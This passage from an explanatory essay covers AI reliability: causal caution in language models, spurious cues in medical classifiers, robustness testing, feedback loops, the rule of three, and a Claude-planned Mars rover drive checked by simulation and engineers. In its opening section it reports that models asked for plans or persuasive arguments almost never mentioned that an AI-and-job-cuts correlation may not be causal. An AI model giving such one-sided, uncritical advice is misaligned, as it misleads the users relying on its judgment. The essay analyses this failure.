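| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

In five of the scenarios, the request was for a plan or a persuasive explanation. Only one of the 200 replies to these requests was cautious.

The drop is less dramatic than it looks. According to the study, both versions of each scenario contain the same statistics, but its appendix shows that those five requests left them out. For example, one academic question reports a correlation of 0.61 between companies' investment in AI and their job cuts, and asks whether AI caused the cuts. The matching request gives the model no correlation to question and only asks how to present AI to a management meeting as a way of cutting jobs.

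The request about report-writing kept its figure, and 34 of the 40 replies to it were cautious. But it also asked how to judge the matter rather than how to carry out a decision. Requests for a plan never included the figures, so the study confounds the type of request with the missing figures, and either could explain the lack of caution. All the prompts were also in Japanese, and one of the four models scored the replies.

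A good consultant who had to argue that AI would cut jobs would probably still mention that the effect is uncertain, but the models almost never did. They could explain the problem when reminded, so they had the knowledge. Users can protect themselves with little effort by including the evidence in their prompt, asking how to judge it before asking for a plan, and asking what else could explain it.

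### When conditions differ from the test

The skin-lesion classifier that treated rulers as a sign of cancer had a different weakness from the pneumonia model. A diagnosis doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so an association can be good enough as long as it holds wherever people use the classifier. Suppose a ruler appears in 60% of the training photographs of malignant lesions and 10% of those of benign ones. A classifier that relied on this would multiply the odds of cancer by six when it found a ruler and more than halve them when it didn't.

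The classifier would raise false alarms in a clinic that measured every lesion. It would do more harm in an app for people who photograph their moles at home. Hardly any of their pictures would include a ruler, so the app would too often label cancers benign. Someone who knew why the rulers were there could have predicted both failures.

Testers can look for such faults by changing something that shouldn't matter, like the colour of the road in the braking example. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues for testing medical models this way in addition to scoring them on exam questions. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), four language models correctly judged that a tweet favoured vaccination, but all four got it wrong after the researchers inserted a claim about how well vaccines work. In another case, renaming the diagnostic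 tests and changing terms in the answer options disrupted the reasoning on a medical exam question.

The study's examples were chosen to illustrate failures, and the average effect of rewording was small. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) also found a modest average effect. Changes to sentence structure lowered accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, which still means at least two and a half times as many errors. These figures are a poor guide to current models because they come from GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, which are very old by 2026 standards.

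Testers also have to change facts that should matter, such as a symptom or a laboratory result. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that language models are also unreliable when the evidence about a patient changes.

A system that learned from past data can sometimes perform well in unfamiliar conditions. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that AI models that forecast probabilities did better than the European physics-based system on record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time they considered. Several earlier studies had found that physics-based models were still better than AI at forecasting record-breaking extremes, which have no precedent in the training data. Wessel and colleagues attribute many of those results to unsuitable comparisons.

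A record temperature, though, is a new value of a familiar quantity, produced by the same physics as an ordinary hot day. Prediction is harder when the mechanism changes, as it would with the windscreen coating that makes wipers unnecessary. Some systems fail after much smaller changes. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes failed when they were forced to take a few detours, even though the city's streets had not changed.

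### When the system changes its own data

If a hospital had followed the pneumonia model and sent patients with asthma home, its records would soon have shown many of them dying. A model retrained on those records would have rated asthma as dangerous, so doctors would have gone back to admitting these patients. The patients would have recovered, and the next model would have rated them as safe again. Each model would have been accurate on its training data but led to a policy that made its predictions wrong.

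A correct warning can also look like a mistake. If a model flags a patient as likely to die and doctors save the patient because of it, the records show a high predicted risk for a patient who survived. Anyone who judged the model by those records would mark it down for the cases in which it helped most. To judge it properly, they would need to answer the counterfactual question of what would have happened without the warning. An experiment in which doctors ignored some warnings at random could estimate the average effect, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better data.

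Hurricane forecasts mostly avoid this problem, since a storm's path doesn't depend on the forecast. But people's use of AI could still affect later forecasts. Brown notes that the AI models were trained on a baseline produced with physics-based models. If weather agencies stopped running the physics-based models because AI forecasts were better, they might lose part of what they need to train the next AI models.

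### What a clean record can prove

A use requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. When GPT-4o raised false alarms about hazards in video clips, it only lost points, but a car that braked hard for each false alarm on a motorway could cause a crash. Reversing a decision can also do harm. In September 2026, as Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's forecasts of its path had the smallest errors overall, but they changed far more from one update to the next than the official ones. Local 10 explains that the Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours.

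For rare and serious failures, people often point to a long record without any. A simple calculation shows how much such a record is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

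p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the true failure rate were above about 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is called the rule of three, because the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

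The calculation assumes that the trials fairly sample the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose a car completes 3,000 test drives without a failure, and only 30 of them are on ice. The upper limit on its failure rate on ice is then about 10%, because only those 30 drives count. A company could correctly advertise a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the mix of roads in its tests. Where half of all winter trips are on ice, the same record would be compatible with a failure on nearly one winter trip in 20.

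Even this correction assumes that the tests included some drives on ice. Correct predictions about asthma patients in intensive care, however many there are, don't put any limit on how many would die at home. To find out, somebody has to try the change or know enough about the causes involved to predict the result. A causal model also helps a tester make better use of a limited number of trials. If ice matters because it reduces grip, the tester can concentrate on slippery surfaces and spend less time on changes that should make no difference, such as the colour of the car.

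### Partial knowledge in people

People act on partial causal knowledge all the time. Most drivers could not explain how anti-lock brakes work, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they act. If driving or practising medicine required a complete causal model, nobody could do either. Demanding causal grasp from a machine may therefore seem unfair, especially if it predicts better than people do.

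The objection is right that no one needs a complete model, but a decision does require knowing what the particular change under consideration will do. A doctor prescribing a drug needs to know that it saves lives, and a randomised trial can show this even if the drug's mechanism is unknown. The pneumonia model contained far more detailed information about risk than any doctor could remember, but not how patients would fare if they were sent home.

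Partial knowledge was also enough to catch the error. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, points out that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule. When the researchers asked the doctors about it, the doctors worked out the likely explanation from what they knew about asthma and how hospitals treat it. Although they had no complete model of pneumonia, they had a little causal knowledge about several things and could see what the program had learned.

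A language model might have helped here, unlike a network trained only on patients' records. It would have read that asthma is a serious risk for people with pneumonia, and if asked, it could probably have suggested intensive care as the explanation. But the study of causal caution suggests that it might not have raised the problem if asked only to plan a new admissions policy.

The comparison with people matters when the alternative is a human decision. Refusing to use a better predictor can also lead to deaths, and a hurricane forecaster who ignored DeepMind's model because it might not understand storms would give worse warnings. A fair comparison tests the system against whoever would otherwise do the job, on the same decisions and in the same conditions. It should also account for scale, because a doctor who misjudges asthma harms only their own patients, while a model used in thousands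 of hospitals would make the same mistake in all of them at once.

### A route on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have used a language model for a task that would be very risky without a check. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and 246 metres across Mars on routes that Claude planned (NASA JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Claude analysed pictures from orbit and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path as a series of waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

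Several of the five questions have worrying answers for a Mars rover. The system's output moves the rover over new ground, and a mistake could be permanent. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. A signal can take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can take over the steering in time.

The record of success gave little reason for confidence either. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, two drives without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Before those drives there was no record at all, so the engineers' confidence had to come from something else.

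Before sending anything to Mars, the engineers ran Claude's commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected position along the route. The simulator supplied much of the causal knowledge the route required, since it computed what the rover would do if it followed the commands. Claude didn't have to be right about every slope as long as the simulation would expose a dangerous mistake.

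The engineers also reviewed the route themselves. JPL's announcement says the AI created it without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's account adds that the engineers then made minor changes. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures from the rover's ground-level cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely.

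A check like this is valuable because it uses different information. A second language model that had seen only the pictures from orbit might well have approved the original route, just as a second answer based on the same driving manuals adds little to the first. Similarly, a simulation can't reveal a hazard that is missing from its map of the ground. The rover's navigation system was a further safeguard, because it can steer around obstacles between waypoints. Even with people reviewing the plans, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time.
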